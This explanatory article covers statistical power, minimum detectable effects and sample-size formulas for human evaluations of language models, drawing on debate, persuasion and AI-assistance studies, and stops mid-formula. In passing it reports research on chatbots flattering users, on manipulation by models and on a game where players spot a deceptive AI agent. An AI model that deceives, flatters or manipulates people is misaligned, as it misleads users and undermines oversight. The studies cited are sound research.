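# Statistical power and inconclusive null results in small human evaluations of language models

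## What statistical power is and why people are asked to judge language models

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real difference of a stated size exists. Researchers in medicine and psychology have worried about it since the 1960s. It matters for research on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because researchers can answer many questions about them only by asking people to judge their output, use them or supervise them. Such studies tend to be small because people's time is expensive, and small studies often find no significant difference.

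Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, obtained a result of this kind. They asked 68 people to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In "debate" sessions two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In "consultancy" sessions a single copy argued for one side, which was the correct one half the time. Half of the judges were sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19. These sceptical judges ended with the right answer in 69.0% of 216 debate sessions and 64.3% of 221 consultancy sessions, a difference of 4.7 percentage points that the paper's text calls not statistically significant (p = 0.2). (A figure caption marks the same difference as significant, but the session counts support the text.)

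Debate may help sceptical judges no more than a single adviser does, or it may help them more, but by an amount too small to detect in 437 sessions. Among judges with mainstream views, debate had a clear advantage of 15.2 points, so anyone who reads the sceptics' result as "no effect" will conclude that debate works only on people who already trust the science.

Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure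 rates. *Statistical Power and Underpowered Statistics* (Reinhart, 2015) describes a similar mistake in road safety. A consultant in Virginia counted 308 accidents at 20 intersections before the state allowed right turns on red lights and 337 afterwards, a difference that was not significant. The highway commissioner then told the governor that there was no significant hazard. Years later, larger datasets showed that about 60% more pedestrians were being run over in right-turn accidents.

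### Questions that need people

A computer can mark a mathematics benchmark against an answer key. Some questions about AI safety have no such key because they are about what people prefer, notice, believe or manage to do.

The most familiar judgments people give are preferences, and developers train models partly on people's choices between answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early case for experiments on the human side of alignment, starts from this practice and argues that a system that learns what people want by asking them many questions also learns from their biases and gaps in knowledge. How much harm this does is a psychological question that better machine learning alone will not answer.

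A related question is whether a human supervisor catches a model's errors. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they can. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, as an intuition, that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it, so whether debate works depends heavily on how good real judges are. Results so far are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people answered questions with a model's help, under several arrangements, and the assisted groups had no overall advantage. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players question AI agents and try to pick out the deceptive one. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, where guessing would have given 50%.

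Researchers also want to know whether a model can persuade or mislead. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that benchmarks are not enough here, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Their team at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with a model or read static cards, and rated the belief again. They then chose whether to act on it, which in one task involved money. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting those tactics in transcripts is a poor substitute for the experiment.

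Finally, some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people, especially novices, can achieve at a task that might be dangerous. A model's own exam score does not measure uplift, because a beginner may fail to ask the right questions or to carry out good advice.

Using AI systems in place of people would be much cheaper. That works if the simulated people behave like real ones, and only a human study can check whether they do. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated their participants, the judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans. The higher accuracy may be welcome to anyone who wants AI judges, but it overestimates how well people do by about eight points.

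Most human studies of language models use one of the following formats, or a mixture.

| Format | What the person does | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one | The share of choices that each system wins |
| Rating scale | Scores an answer, or a belief, on a fixed scale | Average scores, or the change in a score |
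| Accuracy of an assisted judge | Decides a question with a known answer, with a model's help | The percentage correct under different kinds of help, or with none |
| Task completion | Attempts a practical task with or without a model | The share who succeed, or how far or how fast they get |

In all of them, a rater is the person who judges, an item is the thing judged, and a judgment is one rater's verdict on one item.

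### How a study finds or misses an effect

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the basic terms with an example. Suppose 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. Researchers do not know this, so they ask each person in a sample one question and run a test.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that researchers use the test to try to reject, usually that there is no difference. Here, it is that people split evenly between A and B. The p value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Researchers call a result significant if its p value is at or below the significance threshold, which they set before seeing the data, nearly always at 0.05.

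A false positive is a significant result when no difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in about 5% of studies that compare equal systems. A false negative is a non-significant result when a difference does exist. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which still means missing such a difference one time in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that this is too lax for studies of dangerous uplift, where overlooking a hazardous model does more harm than a false alarm, and recommends 95%.

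With 100 people, an exact calculation shows that at least 61 must choose chatbot B for the result to count as significant. Since the true figure is 65%, most samples reach that threshold, and Card and colleagues put the power at over 80%. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must choose B, which happens in only about 30% of studies. The other studies, about 70%, find no significant difference even though nearly two in three people prefer B.

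The 30% of studies that do reach significance overstate the preference for B. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 72% of them prefer B, and the true figure is 65%. This overstatement is called exaggeration error, or Type M error (M for magnitude). If researchers publish only their significant results, a literature of small studies will miss many real effects and inflate the ones it finds.

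Power is always calculated for a particular effect size, meaning how large the difference is. In the chatbot example, the effect size is 15 percentage points above an even split. If it were 10 points, the same 100 people would give far less power. Reinhart works through the equivalent case of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and finds that 100 flips are enough to detect the bias only about half the time. For ratings and other scores, researchers often express the effect size in standard deviations, as Cohen's d, where 0.5 is conventionally considered medium.

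*PieArena* (2026), which compares people with a language model as negotiators, shows why a null result should be reported with an effect size. In one scenario, the difference was 0.186 standard deviations and not significant. The design had 80% power only for differences of 0.465 standard deviations or more, so the paper claims only "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference", which is much more careful than claiming a tie.

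### Standard errors and the square-root rule

Ask a different 100 people about the two chatbots and the percentage will come out a little different. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies in this way from sample to sample. For a percentage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the proportion and n the number of independent judgments.

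The square root arises because random errors in opposite directions partly cancel when they are added. Each judgment has a variance (a measure of spread) of p(1 − p). The variances of independent judgments add, so the number of people who choose B has a variance of n·p(1 − p). The typical error in this count is the square root of its variance, so it grows in proportion to √n. We divide the count by n to get a percentage, so the typical error in the percentage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

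A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and contains the effect sizes that the data do not reject at the 0.05 threshold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method, meaning that over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, though any single interval either does or does not. They also prefer intervals to power for interpreting a finished study, because power depends on the study's plan and does not reflect the data collected. For the *PieArena* result, a rough interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −0.14 to 0.51, so a medium difference is still just inside it.

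The standard error also determines the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a design has an 80% chance of detecting. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss that threshold. For 80% of them to reach it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 standard errors in total.

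For a near-even choice between two chatbots, 25 people give a standard error of 10 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of about 28. With 100 people the figures are 5 and 14, and with 400 they are 2.5 and 7. Each halving of the detectable effect costs four times as many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, shows what this means for real comparisons between models. Detecting a preference 8.2 points away from an even split takes 395 judgments at 90% power, and detecting one of 4.7 points takes 1,175. Margins like these are not rare. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgments on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, 17.6% were within 10 points of an even split. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too few judgments, and should not be read as showing that the models are equally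 good. (A later section gives the sample-size formulas.)

The rule applies to the number of people in each comparison, which may be far smaller than the number in the study. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had a target of 400 participants, set by simulating the experiment with pilot data, and kept 420. Each of its eight combinations of conditions had 39 to 61 people. Comparing two of these combinations uses only about a quarter of the participants, so the standard error is roughly twice as large as when comparing one half of the sample with the other.

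When a study compares two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the sceptical judges, the published counts give a standard error of about 4.5 points and a 95% interval from roughly −4 to +13.5 points, so debate may have been anything from slightly worse than consultancy to much better. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats sessions as independent, although each judge contributed several. By the same calculation, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting an advantage as large as the 15.2 points seen among mainstream judges, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 5 points.

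The data also don't establish that debate helps the mainstream group more. Greenland and colleagues warn against inferring a difference between two groups because one result is significant and the other is not; the difference itself needs a test. The difference here is 10.5 points, with a calculated interval from about −2 to +23, so debate could still help both groups equally.

An ordinary p value could not have shown that debate has no effect on sceptics. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p value can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, and that showing an effect is negligible requires other tools, such as equivalence tests. Those tools also need precise data. Reducing the minimum detectable effect for the sceptical judges from about 12.6 points to 5 would have required roughly 2,800 sessions instead of 437, even if every session came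 from a new judge. At the reported average of 11 minutes a session, that is about 510 hours of judging instead of 80.

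## Deciding how small an effect the study must be able to detect

Whether those extra 430 hours of judging are worth paying for depends on whether a 5-point advantage for debate would matter to anyone. Researchers have to decide the smallest effect that matters before they can calculate a sample size, and that decision determines most of the cost. Raising the power target from 80% to 90% adds about a third to the sample, while halving the smallest effect the study must detect quadruples it. With two equal groups, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 64 people per group, and a difference of 0.2 takes about 393.

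Researchers can choose the smallest effect the study must detect by judging what difference would change a decision, or they can base it on comparable studies or a pilot. Earlier studies and pilots suggest how large the effect is likely to be, but not how large it must be to matter.

### What difference would change a decision

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change a decision or a conclusion, fixed before the data are seen. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, considers it the strongest basis for choosing a sample size. Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so a study planned around an expected effect may have much less power than intended. Researchers who plan around the smallest effect of interest know their risk of missing an effect of that size. They can also design the study to rule out such an effect, which takes few extra participants. In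 Lakens's example, 133 people per group give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and 136 give a 90% chance of ruling out a difference that large if there is no effect.

Choosing the smallest effect that matters is difficult because people disagree about it. Lakens accepts that one researcher may dismiss any effect below 0.3 while another still cares about 0.1, and that the choice is hardest when a question is far from any practical use. But it may be easier than researchers fear. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers suitable materials, and most were able to name a smallest effect size of interest.

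*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) can illustrate the choice. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common economic misconception, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Some participants had first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, and the study measured how much less persuasive this made the model. Without a warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the misconception by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose that a fact-checking service would give up on such conversations only if warnings reduced their effect by at least a quarter. Its smallest effect of interest is then 0.30 points. A quarter is arbitrary, but stating it lets readers dispute it. Anyone who thinks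 that a 10% loss would matter needs a study that can detect 0.12 points. This study was too small for that, because its minimum detectable effect, calculated from its published standard error, was about 0.24 points, or a 20% loss.

### One effect in several units

A "25% loss of persuasion" is easier to debate than "0.20 standard deviations", its equivalent in this experiment, but power software usually requires the effect in standard deviations, so researchers need to convert between them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's main result can be expressed in all the common units. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw no warning and by 0.86 points in the group that saw the strongest one. In the first group, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% in the second.

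| Unit | Effect of the warning | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 0.34 | Subtract one average change from the other |
| Cohen's d | 0.22 | Divide the rating points by the standard deviation, here about 1.53 |
| Relative change | 28% less persuasion | Divide 0.34 by 1.20 |
| Percentage points | 12.3 | Subtract 22.1% from 34.4% |
| Risk ratio | 0.64 | Divide 22.1% by 34.4% |
| Preference share | 56% | Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x |

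The standard deviation, the risk ratio and the preference share are calculated from the published figures. Nobody in this experiment chose between two answers, so the preference share here means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the warning will have the stronger misconception about 56% of the time. Two chatbots whose ratings differ by 0.22 standard deviations should likewise split people's votes about 56 to 44, assuming that ratings of both follow bell curves of equal width and vary independently. The 65% preference for chatbot B in the earlier example corresponds to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations.

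Converting d into percentage points requires a baseline percentage and an assumed distribution. Suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and that the most persuaded 34.4% of the unwarned group count as converts. Shifting the curve down by 0.22 standard deviations leaves 26.6% above the same cutoff, a loss of 7.8 points. The measured loss was 12.3 points, because answers on a short scale do not follow a bell curve. This kind of conversion is good enough for planning, but a paper should report the measured change.

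Ratios depend even more on the baseline. A risk ratio of 0.64 means a drop of 12 points from 34.4%, but a drop of only 0.36 points from 1%. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) test whether chatbots flatter people more in consumer apps than through the interface that developers use. They give planning figures for a difference and for an odds ratio, both with a baseline. Distinguishing 50% from 57% would take 796 responses per condition, or 1,592 in total. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.30 from the same baseline would take 1,839 in total. (The odds are the share of flattering responses divided by the share of all others.) That odds ratio means 50% against 56.5%, so looking for a difference half a point smaller adds about 250 responses. Klem and Peters do not explain why they chose 7 points.

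### What earlier studies and pilots are good for

Effects reported in comparable studies help researchers plan for a realistic effect size. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's style affects people, based its expectations on similar work, which typically reported effects of 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations on outcomes such as trust. The researchers calculated that they would need 170 to 180 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, and ended up with 470 people in three groups. If the groups were equal, the study had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.32 but only about 60% power for an effect of 0.25, the low end of the expected range.

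Published effects tend to be too large, because of exaggeration error and because journals prefer significant results. *Finding the right power balance* reports that replications usually find much smaller effects than the original studies, for example half the size. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives a more extreme example, in which a small earlier study reports an effect of 1.34 but the true effect is 0.5. A new study based on the published figure would have 10 people per group and a 19% chance of finding the effect, instead of the intended 80%. Correcting for publication bias can greatly increase the planned sample, from 17 to 73 people per condition in one of Lakens's examples. An earlier result is also a poor guide if the new study uses a subtler intervention or a different population.

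A pilot avoids publication bias, since researchers see their own result whether or not it is published, but it is usually far too small to estimate the effect precisely. With 15 people per group, an observed effect of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 1.22. If the true effect were at the upper end, the study would need about a dozen people per group. The interval also includes zero, so no sample is certain to be large enough. If researchers go ahead only when the pilot suggests a study small enough to run, the pilots they act on will be the ones that overestimated the effect. Brysbaert's tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes, though useful for testing a procedure. Pilots can also supply a rough standard deviation or baseline rate for the conversions described above.

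### Planning from a first estimate: AI help and later performance

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment and a better-controlled replication, so we can compare the plans that each would have produced. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group solved 74%, a difference of −0.45 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.69 to −0.22).

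The replication recruited 667 people. This time the solve rates were 71% and 77%, a difference of −0.20 (interval −0.36 to −0.03).

Someone planning a follow-up would recruit about 78 people per group based on the first result, or about 393 based on the second. (Liu and colleagues give slightly different effects on the project's web page, −0.42 and −0.19, which lead to about 89 and 435 per group.) If the true effect is 0.20, a study with 78 people per group has about a 24% chance of detecting it.

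The wide confidence interval around the first result was a warning. Lakens recommends repeating the sample-size calculation with both ends of the interval, which here gives a range of about 33 to 324 people per group. A more formal precaution, safeguard power, uses the lower end of a 60% interval instead of the estimate itself. That would have meant planning for an effect of about 0.35 with 128 people per group, which still gives only about 36% power if the true effect is 0.20.

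The two experiments differed in design, so the smaller estimate in the replication doesn't show that the effect itself shrank. The first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI group had help with those problems. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so people who were bad at fractions probably stayed in the AI group and lowered its final score. The replication tested everyone before the AI appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups (about 12% and 13%). It also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared, so that both groups experienced the same interruption. Between the two experiments, the AI group's solve rate rose by 14 points and the control group's by only 3, as expected if the first comparison was unfair to the AI group.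 Chance may also have contributed, since the gap between the two estimates is 0.25 and its calculated interval, from about −0.04 to 0.54, includes zero.

Anyone planning a third study should copy the replication's design and use its estimate. But the interval around that estimate extends to −0.03. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 17,000 people per group, so the researchers have to decide which effects they are willing to miss.

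They also have to choose an outcome. The paper's title puts persistence first, and Liu and colleagues measured it by how often people skipped a problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped more often, by 0.27 standard deviations. In the replication, the difference was 0.10 and not significant, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. A study designed to detect 0.10 would need about 1,570 people per group, four times as many as for the solve rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger than average among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for direct answers. Those people skipped more than the control group (13% of problems against 7%), but they chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is not randomized. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found an effect of 0.42 on skipping with only 168 people in the analysis.

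### The "medium" default

Many researchers skip all this and enter a conventional value. Lakens says the effect size he sees most often in power analyses is a "medium" 0.5, because it is the default in G*Power, a popular free program. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed the labels small, medium and large, later regretted doing so.

Half a standard deviation is a large effect in many evaluations of language models. By the conversions above, it is equivalent to people preferring one chatbot 64% of the time, or a success rate rising from 50% to 69%. Detecting it requires 64 people per group, and with that many, an observed difference below about 0.35 standard deviations can't be significant. Researchers who accept the default often don't notice that they are also accepting this limit.

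The value is defensible if someone can show on other grounds that effects much smaller than half a standard deviation don't matter. A field could also reasonably agree on a common threshold after debating it. Brysbaert has suggested 0.4 for psychology, which is the average effect size in replication projects and several meta-analyses, but Lakens objects that effects vary too much between topics for an average to suit a particular study. If the budget fixed the sample size, it is more honest to say so and report the minimum detectable effect.

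Assuming a large effect by default can also make the required sample size too small to be meaningful. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) assumed a "large" difference between people and models and concluded that 13 participants per group would be enough. The study had 172 people and more than 560 runs of each model, so the assumption did no harm, but exceeding a target of 13 does not show that a study can detect smaller differences.

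More often, the power analysis covers a different comparison from the one readers care about. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an app that uses a language model to help people change their behaviour, had 54 participants, enough to detect moderate improvements over time within the same people. Testing whether the language model caused the improvements requires comparing conditions, and the researchers reported that they would need 352 people to detect an effect of 0.3 in that comparison. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) based its sample size of 42 to 44 people per condition on a medium effect, but its stated main interest was comparing effect sizes across conditions. Assuming rates near 50%, a study with 44 people per condition has 80% power to detect a single effect of about 30 percentage points, whereas a difference between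 two such effects would have to be about 42 points.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied whether talking through a dilemma with a chatbot shifts people's values. With 200 participants split equally among four groups, they had 85% power to detect a medium effect in a test of all four groups together. For comparisons between two groups, they said only that the study could reliably detect a difference of a full standard deviation. When they compared each of three chatbots with a control group, they found effects of 0.37 to 0.51. They could detect these because they measured each person three times, which made the experiment more precise than the power analysis implied. They also reported a minimum detectable effect beside every null result, so readers can judge each comparison separately.

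Requiring power analyses does not solve the problem by itself. *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses* found that study proposals included more power analyses when the guidelines recommended them, but the planned samples were no larger.

### When a small effect matters

For safety questions, the size of an effect on one person can be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm after using a chatbot, and that a new version raises this to two in 10,000. The change is only about 0.01 standard deviations, far below what Cohen called small, but among 100 million users it means 10,000 more people harmed. Detecting it directly would take about 235,000 people per group, which no small study can recruit. Researchers could instead look for the harm in records of real use.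 They could also measure something more common that is thought to lead to the harm, but they would need evidence of that link.

The smallest effect worth detecting also depends on whether effects build up over time. Liu and colleagues argue that the consequences of daily AI use over months or years may be profound if the effects of a session of 10 to 15 minutes accumulate. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effects grow, level off or disappear within an hour. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations per session could matter if it accumulates, though detecting it would take about 6,300 people per group, while an effect of 0.45 may be unimportant if it disappears within an hour. A study that follows people over several weeks would help show which is true, and would do more to establish the smallest effect of interest than another large single-session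 experiment.

In other cases only a large effect matters. For example, a team deciding whether to use debate to check a model's answers may have no use for it unless it raises accuracy by at least 10 points, because debate takes more computing and more of the judges' time than a single adviser. If accuracy starts at 64%, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 330 judgments per condition, while detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,400. The smaller study is the right one for this team, provided that the team doesn't report a null result as showing that debate has no benefit.

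The stakes also affect which errors a study should tolerate. Cohen proposed 80% power because he considered a false positive about four times as serious as a false negative, hence error rates of 5% and 20%. In a test for a dangerous effect, a false negative may be the more serious error. A team that can't recruit more people can still make false negatives less likely by relaxing the significance threshold. In Lakens's example, 50 people per group give 70% power for an effect of 0.5 at the usual 5% threshold. Setting both error rates at 14.9% raises the power to 85%, but it also roughly triples the rate of false positives when there is no effect.

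## Calculating how many raters, items and judgments are needed

Once researchers have chosen an effect size and error rates, they can use a formula to calculate how many judgments they need. The simplest formulas assume that judgments are independent, meaning that one judgment doesn't help predict another. Few human evaluations of language models meet this condition, because raters usually judge several items and several raters judge the same item. This section starts with independent judgments because the corrections for dependence build on that case.

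All the formulas follow from the rule that a design has 80% power for an effect of 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of an average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single judgment and n is the number of judgments. If δ is the smallest effect the study must detect, setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ/√n and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. The 0.84 becomes 1.28 for 90% power and 1.64 for 95%. Most of the work in planning a study is finding the right σ² for the design.

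### Independent judgments

Suppose that each person compares two chatbots once and picks one. To test the preference share against an even split, the number of judgments is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

In this formula, p is the true share of people who prefer one of the chatbots. There are two standard deviations because the significance threshold is based on an even split, where the standard deviation is 0.5, while the chance of passing it depends on the true share. For a true share of 65%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.40)², or about 1.91, and dividing by 0.0225 gives 85.

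| True preference share | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

These figures use a bell-curve approximation. An exact test needs slightly more judgments, about 90 for a true share of 65%. If people may also answer "neither" and the analysis excludes those answers, the figures in the table refer only to decisive votes. If 20% of answers are "neither", getting 194 decisive votes takes about 243 judgments.

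When two separate groups each produce a percentage, such as the share of correct answers with and without a model's help, the formula is:

n per group = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The true percentages in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average.

| True percentages | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
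| 70% and 80% | 294 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,251 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

A five-point difference is easier to detect near 0% or 100%, where percentages vary less from sample to sample. The table also applies in reverse, so detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% also takes 435 people per group.

Comparing two separate groups takes about four times as many judgments as testing one group. Detecting a preference share of 55% takes 783 judgments in total, but detecting a difference between 50% in one group and 55% in another takes 3,130. This is because each group has only half the people, and the difference includes the errors of both groups.

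For average ratings in two groups, the formula is:

n per group = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ² = 15.7 / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, δ is the difference between the averages, and d is Cohen's d, or δ/σ. Many researchers remember the formula as "16 divided by d squared". For d = 0.5, the unrounded formula gives 63 people per group, one fewer than the 64 quoted earlier, because it ignores the need to estimate σ from the study's own data.

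### One point on a 100-point scale

Detecting a small difference in ratings can take more judgments than almost any research team can afford. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) studied four years of ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Crowdworkers and researchers had scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it expressed the meaning of a reference translation. In the 2019 data, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 28.8 points.

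Some translations had received more than one rating, so Wei and Jia could split this spread into two parts. The standard deviation was 21.4 points for disagreement about the same translation and 19.3 points for real differences in quality between translations. (The squares of these figures add up to the square of 28.8.) They then imagined a "perfect annotator", who always gives a translation the average score it would get from infinitely many raters. Using this annotator removes the disagreement, but the translations still differ in quality, so a sample of them can make either system look better than it is. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point between two systems takes at least 10,000 judgments even from this annotator.

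They used 95% power. With their inputs, the formula for averages gives about 9,650 judgments per system at 95% power, so the published figure appears to be a count for each system. At the usual 80%, it would be about 5,800. Real raters would need 13,000 per system, since their ratings have 2.2 times the variance. (The main text of the paper calls 19.27 a variance, but its appendix shows that it is a standard deviation. Anyone who enters it in the formula as a variance will plan a study 19 times too small.)

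A one-point difference may not matter to users, but the top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of each other, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,450 real judgments per system. This estimate is too high in one respect, because it treats the two systems' translations as separate samples. Competing systems usually translate the same sentences, and a sentence that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

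### Paired judgments

When a study measures the same items or the same people under both conditions, the analysis can use the difference within each pair:

n pairs = 7.85 × σ_D² / δ², where σ_D² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

σ_D is the standard deviation of the differences, and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements in a pair. If ρ were 0.5 for the perfect annotator's scores of two systems, about 2,900 sentences would be enough to detect a 1-point difference at 80% power. With two judgments per sentence, one for each system, that is 5,800 judgments in total instead of 11,700.

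For right or wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every pair in which both conditions had the same outcome and asks whether the remaining pairs favour one condition. Its sample size is:

n pairs = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here ψ is the share of pairs in which the outcomes differ, and δ is the difference in accuracy. Take a set of claims that people judge correctly 70% of the time with one kind of help and 75% with another. If the two verdicts on a claim were unrelated, they would differ on 40% of claims, and the study would need 1,254 pairs, practically the same as the number per group for separate groups. If they differ on 25%, it needs 783 pairs, and if they differ on 15%, 469. (The next section covers what pairing saves in practice.)

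Card and colleagues give an example with two models that answer the same test questions. Only the better model is right on 6% of questions and only the worse one on 4%, so they differ on 10% and the better model is 2 points more accurate. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. The formula gives 1,960 questions for 80% power.

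Miller extends the paired formula to models that may answer the same question differently each time:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The number of questions is n, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The variance of model A's repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions, is σ_A², and K_A is the number of times A answers each question; σ_B² and K_B are the same for model B. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, repeated answers don't vary and δ is 3 points, which gives 969 questions. Miller mistakenly derives 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions give 1/12, and so 727 questions; 1/9 and 969 are right for a correlation of one third.

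In a second example of the formula, with 198 questions, sampling 10 answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would add little, because most of the remaining variance comes from ω², and only adding questions can reduce that part. The same reasoning applies to human judgments, with K as the number of raters per item, as long as every judgment comes from a different person.

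### Several judgments of the same item

Suppose that 100 items each receive three judgments. Some items make every rater prefer chatbot B, so the second and third verdicts on an item partly repeat the first. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per item and ρ is now the within-item correlation. ρ is 0 if two judgments of the same item are no more alike than judgments of different items, and 1 if raters always agree. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments. With three judgments per item and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so the 300 judgments are as informative as about 188 independent ones.

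| Raters per item (100 items, correlation 0.3) | Judgments | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 154 |
| 3 | 300 | 188 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 333 |

Adding a third rater for every item adds the equivalent of only 34 independent judgments, while adding 100 new items with one rater each would add 100. Several raters per item are still useful when researchers want to measure agreement or need a reliable verdict on each item.

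Planning a study requires multiplying by the correction instead of dividing by it. Detecting a 60% preference share takes 194 independent judgments, so this design needs 194 × 1.6, or 311 judgments, which 104 items with three raters each would provide.

The correction can be much larger than 1.6. Miller found that allowing for shared passages in DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, made the standard error three times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

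The same formula works for people who judge many items, with m as the number of judgments per person. It applies only when each person or item belongs to one condition. If every person judges both systems, habits that affect both ratings equally, such as giving high marks to everything, cancel out in the comparison, and the simple design effect overestimates the loss of precision. The loss then depends on how much people differ in which system they prefer.

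### When every rater judges every item

Many evaluations have a few raters who all score the same items from two systems. A different set of raters might have preferred the other system, and so might a different set of items, so the standard error has to allow for both. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive it for more than a dozen designs. When every rater scores both systems on every item:

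variance of the difference = σ_R²/R + σ_I²/I + 2σ_E²/(R × I)

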